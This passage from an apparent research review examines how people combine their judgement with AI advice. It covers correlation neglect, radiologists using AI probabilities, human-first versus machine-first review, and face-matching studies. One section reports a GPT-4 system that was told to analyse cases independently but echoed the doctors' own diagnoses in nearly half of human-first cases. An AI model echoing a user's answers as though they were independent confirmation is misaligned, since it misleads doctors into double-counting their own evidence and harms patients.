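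The boundary between medium and high overlap depends on how much everyone knows beforehand. It is 75% in the table but rises to 100% with no prior knowledge, so the high-overlap row no longer applies. Double counting makes a reviewer overconfident, which pushes her estimates too far from the usual value. This matters less when she answers yes or no than when she has to give a number, because overconfidence harms a yes-or-no decision only if it puts her on the wrong side of the line. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, studies yes-or-no decisions with even odds and finds that the combination has a useful range unless the overlap is complete.

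The officer and software in the running example are in the low-overlap row. The number of clues is proportional to the square of d′, so the software has nine clues for every four of hers. Even if it had all four of hers, the overlap would be 44%. If she ignored this overlap, her d′ would still be 2.84, well above the 2 she achieves alone but below the software's 3. A redundant machine can therefore make a reviewer less accurate than she is alone only if it isn't much better than she is. With a much better machine, the risk is that her review makes the decisions less accurate than the machine's own.

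### Radiologists with an AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) looked for these mistakes in professionals. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimate the probability of various abnormalities. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had only the X-ray.

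The researchers used three designs. In one, 159 radiologists worked under all four conditions but never saw the same patient twice. In another, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under every condition, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient. In the third, the remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Accuracy here means agreement with the average judgement of five chest specialists.

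On the two main abnormalities, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, the average distance between their estimates and the AI's fell by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve significantly. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they could use information that the AI lacked. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for all 15 findings that the AI covered and found that 90.1% of judgements were correct without the AI and 90.6% with it.

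The flat average concealed gains and losses. The AI helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it gave a middling probability. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula like Rastogi and colleagues', but in logarithms:

Log odds with the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds without the AI)

A perfect reasoner would set both weights to 1 and count as evidence from the AI only what it adds to her own reading. The researchers compared this measure of the AI's evidence with one that ignores the radiologist's reading, and the second fitted far better. With it, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the proper weight and also treated that evidence as independent of what they had seen.

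Ignoring the dependence can even move a reviewer in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients and the AI reports a 30% probability. Taken alone, this makes an abnormality more likely. But a radiologist who has seen a large, clear shadow would expect the AI to report something like 80% if the shadow were a real abnormality, so 30% should make her doubt that it is. In 22.5% of readings, the AI's evidence taken alone pointed the wrong way for that radiologist, as in this example, and seeing it increased the average error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25%, it pointed the right way and was not too strong, and the error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining half or so, it pointed the right way but too strongly, and the error rose by 3.2 points, so the effects nearly cancel across all readings.

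This is good evidence that the radiologists combined the two sources badly, because a perfect reasoner would have become more accurate. The evidence for the exact mistake is less direct, because nobody can observe what a radiologist saw in an X-ray. The researchers inferred it from the probabilities the radiologist gave without the AI, and they had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. They tested one rival explanation, that radiologists raise their estimates readily but are afraid to rule anything out. It can't account for the cases in which radiologists correctly lowered their estimates after a reassuring AI prediction.

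### When two mistakes offset each other

Giving the machine too little weight reduces the harm from double counting. In the worked case, an officer who adds only half of the program's total to her own reaches a d′ of 3.21, very close to the best that any single weight allows. She does worse than she would alone only if she adds more than 83% of it. Training her to give the program full credit for its accuracy, without mentioning the overlap, would make her less accurate.

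Kong and colleagues give the general condition for yes-or-no decisions. With β now standing for the weight that a neglectful reviewer puts on the machine, where 1 is full weight, a machine can make her worse than she is alone only if:

λ > 1 − β/2

If a reviewer gives the machine full weight, the overlap must exceed 50% for the machine to make the reviewer less accurate. The radiologists gave the AI a relative weight of about 0.3 (0.26 divided by 0.88), so the overlap would have to exceed roughly 85%. This helps explain why the AI made them less accurate in particular kinds of case but not overall.

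Reviewers lose a lot of accuracy by giving a machine too little weight when it is good and its information overlaps little with theirs. Kong and colleagues examined data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two older language models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The models raised the workers' accuracy from 61% to 82%, although the workers gave the models' answers only about 29% of the proper weight. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. They followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. A simulated rule that weighed the workers' confidence against GPT-4o's usual accuracy on each question followed it in 92% of disagreements and was right 87.7% of the time.

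With Llama-3.1-8b, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. The workers could read the model's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong, which a rule based on two numbers can't do.

### How much overlap is there?

The harmful cases all need substantial overlap, and ChatBench had little. Kong and colleagues estimate it at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b. It was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. These figures are rough because the researchers had to infer the workers' evidence from their stated confidence. Two judges looking at the same photograph or X-ray probably share much more evidence than a worker and a language model do.

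Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the type of task and stays about the same as machines improve. They reason that if each new version picks up more clues at random from the same pool, it gains familiar and unfamiliar ones in constant proportion. The difference between the two language models suggests that this is only an approximation. They also point out that overlap changes if the machine gets a new kind of data or if people start looking at different things. An infrared camera at the passport desk would give the software clues that no officer has. An officer who searches for confirmation after a flag would increase the overlap, because she would collect clues that the software had already used.

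The prediction that machines will eventually do better alone therefore depends on the pool of clues staying fixed and on people continuing to use the machine's answer in the same way.

### Can reviewers learn to allow for it?

Enke and Zimmermann's students showed little sign of improvement over ten tasks without feedback. Students in a related experiment traded on such estimates and saw the true value after every round, but they still learned little. Drawing attention to the overlap did help, and students neglected it substantially less when they switched between the independent and the averaged numbers and were told to note which kind they were seeing. A screen that listed the features behind the software's score might do the same for an officer, but the officer would have to discover how the information overlapped, which those students already knew exactly.

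She would learn only slowly from experience at the desk how often she and the software make the same mistakes. If their errors in the running example were independent, both would be wrong about 11 travellers in 1,000. At an error correlation of 0.4, the number would be 27. To notice the difference, she would need to learn the truth about hundreds of travellers, including those that neither she nor the software stopped.

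Reviewers change how much they rely on a machine over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. The drop could reflect well-founded trust or growing complacency. Either could develop without the radiologists learning when their evidence overlaps with the software's.

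A single level of trust can't solve the problem if the overlap varies from case to case. An officer who has heard a traveller give a confused account of his journey knows something the software doesn't, so she should give her own view more weight than usual. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people instead give an algorithm the same weight whether or not they have such knowledge. According to *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), Balakrishnan and colleagues found that, consistent with this hypothesis, people relied on algorithms too much when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable.

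### Why fusion needs joint data to avoid the same mistake

In the worked case, a computer that adds the two totals double-counts as the neglectful officer does, and has the same d′ of 3.13. A rule with weights fitted to joint data on both scores and the true answers gives the program's total a weight of 0.36 and has a d′ of 3.21. Agarwal and colleagues fitted such a rule to the AI's probabilities and the readings that radiologists made without the AI. The combination had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone.

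The fitted rule still falls short of the 3.32 available from counting all 11 clues once. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that any weight on a forecast applies equally to its shared and its private information. The rule therefore can't increase the weight on the program's one new clue without also increasing the weight on the three old ones. A reviewer could in principle do better if the program showed her its clues separately and she counted only the new one.

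Joint data can also improve the machine. Amin and colleagues recommend training systems to predict what people miss. If the program in the worked case swapped one of its three shared clues for a new one, its d′ would still be 2, but the officer who adds the totals would reach a d′ of 3.30 instead of 3.13 without learning anything about overlap.

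## Does it help if the reviewer decides first?

In human-first review, the reviewer commits to an answer before seeing the machine's output. The officer at the passport desk can still change her mind when the software's score appears, but she has already compared the faces without seeing a flag, and the computer has a record of any disagreement between her first answer and the score.

In the contingent criterion model, deciding first makes no difference. The evidence from the faces and the flag adds up to the same total in either order, so an officer who weighs both correctly is right in 94.9% of cases whether she sees the flag first or last. Order matters only if it changes something that the model holds fixed. If she sees the flag first, she may look less carefully at the faces or search for confirmation. Answering first guards against both, but she may then defend her answer and move too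 little towards a better one.

In the running example these two losses are almost equal. An officer who only glances at the faces but weighs each flag perfectly is right in 93.3% of cases. An officer who looks properly but defends her first answer, and so makes only half the ideal shift in her criterion, is right in 93.0%. But their mistakes are very different. Per 1,000 travellers, the software gets 67 wrong and 933 right. The officer who glances corrects about one of the wrong answers and changes about one of the right answers to a wrong one. The officer who defends her first answer corrects 42 and makes 45 right answers wrong. Anyone who looked only at the cases the software got wrong would conclude that deciding first is far better.

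### Does a first answer weaken the machine's influence?

In the dog X-ray experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, 11 veterinary radiologists saw the software's output from the start and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. Final diagnoses matched the software's output on 91% of findings in the machine-first group and 89% in the human-first group. The gap looks small because most findings were absent and nobody disputed their absence. Among the findings that the software flagged, the machine-first group reported 71% and the human-first group 65%.

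Findings near the 60% likelihood threshold for showing a red triangle give better evidence of influence. A finding at 61% is barely more probable than one at 59%, so a radiologist who ignored the triangles should report both about equally often. The machine-first group reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, while the human-first group reported 25% and 40%. The human-first radiologists made nearly all their decisions before seeing any triangles, so most of their 15-point rise probably reflects differences in the findings themselves. Subtracting that rise from the machine-first group's 28-point rise gives a rough estimate of 13 points for anchoring.

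The influence also varied with the urgency of the finding. When the software flagged a finding that needed immediate treatment, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%). For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have taken more care when the dog's life was at risk, but the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

The radiologists who decided first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the software. People in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed were more willing to change their answers, but still reluctant. They switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. With these rates, the earlier formula for review gives the passport officer an accuracy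 of 88.0%, better than her own 84.1% but well below the software's 93.3%.

An experiment on predicting rearrest produced the opposite effect on agreement. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked 531 online workers to estimate how likely offenders in Pennsylvania were to be rearrested within three years, and to predict whether they would be. The workers first judged 14 cases with feedback but no assistance, then 25 with a statistical tool that displayed its own probability estimate. About half saw this estimate immediately, and the others answered first and could then revise their answers.

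When people answered before seeing the tool's estimate, their answers were on average 18.8 percentage points away from it. After they saw the estimate and revised their answers, the distance fell to 13.3 points, compared with 16.1 points for people who saw the estimate from the start. If seeing the estimate first had anchored people, the group that saw it first should have ended up closer to it. In both groups, people's yes-or-no predictions disagreed with the tool's in 34.6% of cases.

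The displays may explain part of the conflict between the two results. The radiologists saw a red triangle that they could accept or reject, while the rearrest tool gave only a percentage, which is easy to average with one's own estimate. Revising was also more work for the radiologists, who had to reopen a finished list of 33 findings. The online workers could change only two answers, and the invitation to revise may have suggested that they should. Expertise could also matter, since the radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and the workers were laypeople. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so all three explanations are guesses.

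Differences in subject matter alone can't explain the conflicting results. Fogliato and colleagues report that Green and Chen had earlier found, on similar predictions, that having people answer first made them more accurate. The rearrest experiment found no difference in accuracy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyzes that experiment and questions its result as well. The best performance a rational decision-maker could have achieved differed between the two groups, so similar raw scores don't prove that both groups used the tool equally well.

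### Why accuracy hardly changes

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice, which they call *cognitive forcing functions*. One design made people answer first, another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. For each photograph of a meal, the 199 online participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. For comparison, some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some worked without the AI.

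When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. The forcing designs raised this to 27%, but people with no AI reached 49%. The increase from the forcing designs is medium to large by the usual conventions, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.66 (the difference between two averages in standard deviations, not the d′ of a judge). The forcing designs also reduced the share of people who accepted the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%.

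Across all the meals, however, people were right 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% without them, an effect size of 0.03. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that the forcing designs lowered accuracy on the other three quarters from about 72% to 67%, which nearly cancelled out the gain on the AI's errors. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the benefit may come from any pause for thought and not specifically from recording an answer.

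Doctors did at least as well when they could use the AI from the start as when they made their own diagnosis first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases in an hour. The AI was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its analysis with the doctor's. In the machine-first group, 27 doctors could use it from the start. The other 43 first made a diagnosis with ordinary reference sources, then consulted the AI and kept or revised their answers. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from.

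The human-first doctors scored 75% before they consulted the AI and 82% afterwards, while the machine-first doctors scored 85%. Both groups improved, whereas *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The three-point gap between the groups could easily be chance, because the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of ten. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the machine-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

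The overall results of the four experiments look like this:

| Task | Machine-first | Human-first | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in dog X-rays | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| Predicting rearrest | 57.4% | 57.6% | About 66% |
| Finding the ingredient | 56% | 57% (all three forcing designs) | 75% |
| Diagnosing written cases | 85% | 82% | 87% |

The machine alone scored highest in every row, although its lead in the doctors' row could be due to chance. With a machine this good, reviewers lose more accuracy by rejecting its right answers than by accepting its wrong ones, and deciding first makes them more likely to reject right answers. If the machine were less accurate than its reviewers, sticking to their first answers would help. These experiments therefore can't show how the two orders compare when the machine is poor, which is when deciding first should help most.

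The X-ray results show the same trade-off as the meal results, but a smaller one. Among the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, the machine-first group was right more often when the software was right (96% compared with 94%) and less often when it was wrong (62% compared with 66%). Because so few findings were present, the hit and false alarm rates are more informative than overall accuracy. They give a d′ of about 2.5 for the software, 2.4 for the machine-first group and 2.3 for the human-first group, so the ranking is the same and the gaps are still small.

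Sleep scoring may be an exception. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight professional scorers to mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. The scorers either saw an AI's suggestions from the start or marked the recording by hand first and then used the suggestions as a quality check. They counted arousals more accurately when they marked by hand first. When the check also showed the AI's confidence and the signals behind each suggestion, scorers did about 30% better at identifying individual arousals than with the suggestions alone.

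However, each condition used a different patient's recording, so differences between conditions could reflect the difficulty of the recording as well as the timing of the help. The AI had missed 11 of 209 arousals in the recording used for the later check with explanations, and 57 of 230 in the one used for explained help from the start. Kraft and colleagues corrected for part of this by comparing the scorers' results with the AI's own on the same recording. The correct answers also came from the hospital dataset that had trained the AI, so scorers could improve their results by adopting the AI's habits. This is a serious problem because experts disagree so much in this field. When the scorers worked by hand, their agreement was only about 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

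### Time, second opinions and what users think

Answering twice takes longer in most of these experiments. In the rearrest experiment, the human-first group spent 14.9 minutes on their assessments and the machine-first group 11.4, a difference of about eight seconds for each of the 25 assisted cases. The doctors averaged 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six human-first doctors who had not followed the instructions. The sleep scorers also took longer when the help came later, and most preferred to have it from the start.

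The radiologists are the exception, averaging about 190 seconds per X-ray in both groups. This may be because the human-first group often spent little time on the software's output after revealing it. Individual radiologists also took anywhere from about one minute to more than six, so an experiment with 19 people could easily miss a real difference.

When radiologists reported a finding that the software had not flagged, the machine-first group asked for a second opinion in 11% of cases, compared with 6% in the human-first group. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. The machine-first radiologists apparently treated a missing flag as a reason for doubt, while the others had already made up their minds before they discovered the disagreement. Some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so a few individuals may have driven these differences.

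An agency that wants a second look at disagreements should therefore have the computer refer them automatically, as the tie-breaker rule does, rather than wait for the reviewer to ask. This is possible in human-first review because the computer has the reviewer's first answer. In machine-first review, the computer can't distinguish a reviewer who agreed with the flag from one who gave in to it.

Radiologists who had to answer before seeing the AI's output called it useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% for those who saw the output first. They also rated its effect on their speed lower, at 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2. Only the difference in speed ratings came close to statistical significance. At least 95% of each group said they would use the AI in their daily work.

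In the meal experiment, people found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so choosing an interface by user survey could mean choosing the one that lets the most errors through. The forcing designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more. On meals where the AI was wrong, this half of the participants got both the ingredient and the replacement right 11% of the time with the forcing designs, up from 2%. For the other half, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Yet it was the first group that liked the forcing designs significantly less than immediate advice.

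### When the machine sees the reviewer's answer

Hiding the machine's output protects the person's judgement but doesn't stop the person's answer from influencing the machine. In the diagnosis trial, the doctors who decided first pasted their own answers into the AI system along with the case. According to the trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the researchers had anticipated this risk and instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer.

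The AI did not reliably follow these instructions. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the human-first cases. When the AI had produced its list without seeing a doctor's answers, that figure was only 3%. The researchers call this the AI anchoring on the clinician. A doctor who sees her own diagnosis in the AI's list may take it as confirmation when it partly reflects her own answer, and so count her own evidence twice.

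The echo also complicates the comparison between the two groups, because they did not receive equally independent advice. The machine-first doctors' better final diagnoses may be partly due to the quality of that advice as well as its timing. A hospital could avoid the problem by giving the AI only the case and storing its answer before the doctor enters one. Face-matching software at a passport desk doesn't have this problem, because it never receives the officer's score.

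### Why human-first review is not fusion

Human-first review, like fusion, starts with two judgements made separately, but the reviewer then decides how to use the software's score. If the officer enters 30, sees the software's 80 and stays at 30, the traveller goes through, whereas averaging the two scores would have sent him for the check. The accuracy of human-first review therefore still depends on how the reviewer responds to advice.

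The reviewer's recorded first answer can still be combined with the machine's afterwards using a fusion rule, provided the machine's answer was independent too. Berger and colleagues did this with the rearrest data, applying their tie-breaker rule to answers people gave before seeing the tool's estimate. It could be worth trying with the X-rays, where the radiologists revised so little that their final diagnoses were almost unaided. With a d′ of 2.3 for the radiologists, 2.5 for the software and an assumed error correlation of 0.4, the best-weighting formula gives a combined d′ of about 2.9. The real correlation could be higher, which would make the gain smaller.

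Once the truth about a case is known, an agency can also use its officers' first answers to measure their unaided accuracy, how much their errors overlap with the software's, and how well they use advice, without running a separate trial. Everett and colleagues, for example, used the initial answers from doctors in the human-first group as the baseline for both groups.

Such data are less reliable when reviewers put little effort into their first answers. An officer who knows she can revise everything a moment later may enter the first number that comes to mind. In the rearrest experiment, only the revised answers counted towards the human-first group's bonus, but the researchers didn't tell participants this because they wanted equal effort on both answers. An agency couldn't hide from staff who use the system every day that only the revised answer counts. It would have to give them a reason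 to take the first answer seriously, for example by including it in their accuracy records or giving it a fixed weight in the final decision.

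## What has face matching shown about both arrangements?

Deciding whether two photographs show the same stranger is one of the few tasks on which researchers have measured both fusion and review. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, report that human error rates of 10% to 20% are common even with good photographs. They also cite a test in which passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, and individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%. Fusion has performed well on this task and review poorly, but they were tested with different people and very different software.

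### Averaging blind judgements

The best-known result on combining human and machine scores comes from Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. They tested 57 forensic facial examiners, whose comparisons can be used as evidence in court, along with other specialists, fingerprint examiners and students. Everyone rated the same 20 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from strong support for "same person" to strong support for "different people". The examiners had three months and could use their own tools. Four algorithms scored the same pairs, and no participant saw their scores. The researchers then rescaled each algorithm's scores to match the human scale and averaged them with one person's ratings.

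The median examiner had an AUC of 0.93, and the best algorithm, from 2017, had 0.96. When the researchers averaged one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's scores, the median AUC was 1.0, meaning that for at least half of the examiners, every same-person pair scored higher than every different-person pair. Averaging two examiners' ratings was less accurate than averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores. Adding the oldest algorithm's scores, which were about as accurate as a student's ratings, did not improve on an examiner's accuracy.

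The perfect median is weaker evidence because the test was so short. With 12 same-person pairs and 8 different-person pairs, the AUC summarises only 96 comparisons, and the best algorithm's score is equivalent to getting four of them in the wrong order. One badly scored pair could account for all four, so an examiner may have needed to correct the algorithm only once. The researchers also chose pairs that were hard for people and for older software. Algorithms have improved greatly since 2017, so the result is now mainly of historical interest as a comparison between people and machines.

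In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) asked whose judgments are worth averaging with an algorithm's. They used 84 face pairs from the Expertise in Facial Comparison Test. The 73 participants, including 27 examiners and 32 students, had seen each pair for 30 seconds. The algorithm was the oldest from the 2018 study. Its AUC was 0.68 on the 20 hard pairs and 0.947 on these 84, which shows how much an algorithm's measured ability depends on the choice of pictures.

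Averaging a person's scores with the algorithm's raised the mean AUC from the algorithm's 0.947 to 0.962, but 18 of the 73 people made the algorithm's results worse. The benefit shrank steadily as the gap in ability between person and algorithm grew. People whose AUC was up to 0.092 below the algorithm's still tended to help, and using the algorithm alone when the person was weaker than that raised the mean to 0.969. However, the researchers chose this cut-off on the same data they used to test it. The best cut-off on the 20-pair test was 0.188, so an agency couldn't just adopt either figure. On that test, averaging the best algorithm with each of the 184 participants, including students, gave a mean AUC of 0.944, slightly below the algorithm's own, so the perfect median depended on having examiners.

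The cut-off on the 84 pairs fits the theory of fusion fairly well. AUCs of 0.855 and 0.947 correspond to d′ values of about 1.5 and 2.3, so the weaker judge's d′ had to be at least 65% of the stronger one's for fusion to beat the stronger judge alone. The equal-weighting formula puts this threshold at 41% if the judges' errors are independent, and at 65% if the errors have a correlation of about 0.37. That is close to the 0.4 that Steyvers and colleagues estimated for people and image networks. The calculation is rough because it assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal spread, and the same method gives a correlation near zero for the 20-pair test.

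### How a label moves a reviewer

The first experiments on human review used invented software. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) labelled each pair of faces before people judged it. In three experiments, people were less accurate on pairs with wrong labels. Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the labels might draw attention away from the faces.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested that explanation. They analysed answers from 343 volunteers who rated 12 pairs of faces on paper. Some saw no labels. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair and believed the labels came from a computer or another person. The labels were right half the time.

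Volunteers accepted two different people as a match 25% of the time when the pair was labelled "same person" and 17% of the time when it was labelled "different people". Their ability to tell matches from mismatches (d′) was 1.24 under one label, 1.38 under the other and 1.39 with no label, differences small enough to be chance. The criterion moved by 0.22 standard deviations between the two labels, as the contingent criterion model would predict. It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person. These results count against the idea that labels distract people, although volunteers with 12 pairs and no time limit had little reason to become complacent, as a border officer might in the sixth hour of a shift.

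Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the experiment with a digital mask over one face in each pair. The distance between the two criteria rose from 0.21 to 0.45, which they describe as a growing cognitive bias. But the masks also cut people's d′ from about 1.7 to 0.9, and a reviewer with weaker evidence of her own should rely more on the label. Under the formula for the ideal criterion, the distance should have grown by a factor of 1.8 if the label's reliability stayed fixed. It grew by a factor of 2.1, so most of the increase looks like a sensible response to a harder task. A more worrying result is that people were just as confident with the masks as without them, although their accuracy had dropped from about 80% to between 63% and 70%.

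In a second experiment, Barragan and colleagues told people that the algorithm was right either 65% or 95% of the time. For masked faces, the distance between the criteria was 0.16 in the 65% group and 0.25 in the 95% group, and the researchers conclude that knowing about errors weakens the algorithm's influence. But anyone who believed the 95% figure should have shifted much further, since the ideal distance is nearly 6 when d′ is about 1. People had reason to doubt the figure, because the labels were again right only half the time, and the share of the 95% group who trusted the algorithm fell from 69% to 53% during the task. An experiment with random labels can show that people are swayed, but not how much a good system would help them.

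### Reviewers beside an accurate system

Carragher and Hancock therefore took the answers they showed volunteers from a real network. It classified all 168 pairs in the Expertise in Facial Comparison Test correctly, so they created some errors by reversing its answers on pairs where its decision had been closest. British volunteers judged 84 pairs alone and another 84 with the system's answer on the screen. They knew the system's exact accuracy, which was 97.6% in the first two experiments. In the second, they also saw a similarity score.

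Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, used an easier test with 160 Americans and a system that was right 95% of the time. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, made the task harder by showing 129 participants each pair for only 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants recorded an answer, saw the system's, and then gave a final one, so this was human-first review.

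| Experiment | People alone | People with the system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, label only | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and Hancock, label and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and colleagues | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Hua and colleagues | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

Carragher and colleagues pooled the participants in the first two rows and found that their accuracy rose from 75.8% to 85.0% with the system's help. Control groups without the system did not improve, so practice doesn't explain the gain. But in every row, people would have done better if they had simply copied the system's answers.

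Failing to beat the system is a weak criticism by itself, because there was almost no room to beat it. By the formulas of the contingent criterion model, a reviewer with the average d′ from the first experiment, 1.67, could reach 97.7% with a perfect shift in her criterion, a tenth of a percentage point more than the system alone. Her best policy is to defer in nearly every case. The size of the shortfall is more telling, because copying the system's answers would have removed nine-tenths of the participants' errors, and they removed about a third. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues later compared these data with statistical models of combined decisions in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) report in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* that the results matched some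 of the least efficient models.

Participants overruled the system's correct answers and also accepted wrong ones. When the system wrongly matched two different people, participants' accuracy on those pairs fell 15 percentage points from the unaided level, compared with 3 points in the control group. Carragher and Hancock also tested a system that erred only on pairs that more than 89% of people get right, and participants still often accepted its errors. Mueller and colleagues note that participants did no better with this system than with one that erred on hard pairs.

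Time pressure made people rely on the system more. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the system helped most when people had 2 seconds to view the faces, and final accuracy was similar at 2, 5 and 10 seconds (77.6%, 79.3% and 79.8%). When the system was wrong, accuracy fell between the first and final answers by 44% of its initial level at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. These differences could be due to chance, since each person saw only two system errors per viewing time.

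Hua and colleagues' counts also give rough values for the two unknowns in the formula for review. Participants switched to the system's answer in about half of the cases where it correctly contradicted them and in between 31% and 45% of the cases where it wrongly contradicted them, so they could barely tell good corrections from bad ones. However, the photographs had disappeared by then, so participants couldn't take a second look, as an officer with a traveller in front of her could.

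### Who reviews well

People who viewed the system favourably tended to gain more from it. Among the participants that Carragher and colleagues pooled, those who would choose a computer as their next partner had gained 12.9 percentage points from the system, while those who preferred a person had gained 5.6. The researchers had asked this question after the task, when a good experience with the system might have shaped the answer. In the new experiment, they asked about trust beforehand. The 130 people who trusted the system improved by a median of 10 points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not.

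The trusting group did worse on the two pairs the system got wrong. Without the system's label, both groups got about 1.6 of these 2 pairs right. With the wrong label, the trusting group got 1.06 right and the distrustful group 1.33. Trusting the system was still worthwhile because it made only two errors in 40.

Fifteen people scored 100% with the system's help and another 22 scored 97.5%, so 37 of the 160 beat the system. Carragher and colleagues suggest that such people, who tended to be good at matching faces and to trust automation, may suit jobs that involve working with face recognition. Some of the 37 were probably lucky. If all 160 people had the same true accuracy of 91.3%, chance would produce about four perfect scores and 16 scores of 97.5% on a 40-pair test. More people than that got these scores, which suggests that people do differ in accuracy, but an agency would have to test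 its candidates twice to know whom to hire. Three people who had made no mistakes alone made one, two and three mistakes with the system's help.

People's confidence in their own ability had almost no relation to their accuracy, so asking candidates how good they are would not be much use. It is also unclear whether skilled matchers make better reviewers. Carragher and Hancock found no relation between unaided d′ and the gain from the system, while Mueller and colleagues found that better matchers used its advice somewhat better. Participants seemed to foresee their own reluctance to defer to the system. Carragher and colleagues told participants that it was right 95% of the time, but on average they expected to score 81.5% with its help.

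### When impostors are rare

In most of these tests, about half of the pairs showed different people. Fysh and Bindemann made such pairs rarer, but their invented software gave the right answer on only 60% of trials. Mueller and colleagues built a test of 160 pairs in which only 16 showed different people. They used the unaltered output of a real system, which was right every time. They told participants, all Londoners, that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Each person rated a pair without help and then again with the system's output. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

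Nobody in either group scored 100%, although everyone could have by copying the algorithm's answers. The two groups had almost the same d′, a measure of how well they told matches from mismatches. But the people who saw only labels had a looser criterion for saying "same person" and so missed more of the mismatches, which at a passport desk would let more impostors through.

The researchers attribute this bias to the steady run of "match" labels. But a third group who never saw any software had a similar bias, so the rarity of mismatches may be enough to produce it. If so, the similarity score reduced a bias that people would have had anyway. The groups also came from separate experiments, run one after another, so they may have differed in other ways.

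People who saw the score changed their ratings a lot when it was far from the threshold and only a little when it was close. People who saw only a label changed their ratings by the same amount in both cases, which left them overconfident on the pairs where a system is most likely to be wrong. Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing the score. Showing it didn't raise d′ here, but the system made no errors, so the score couldn't have helped anyone catch one.

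### What the contrast proves

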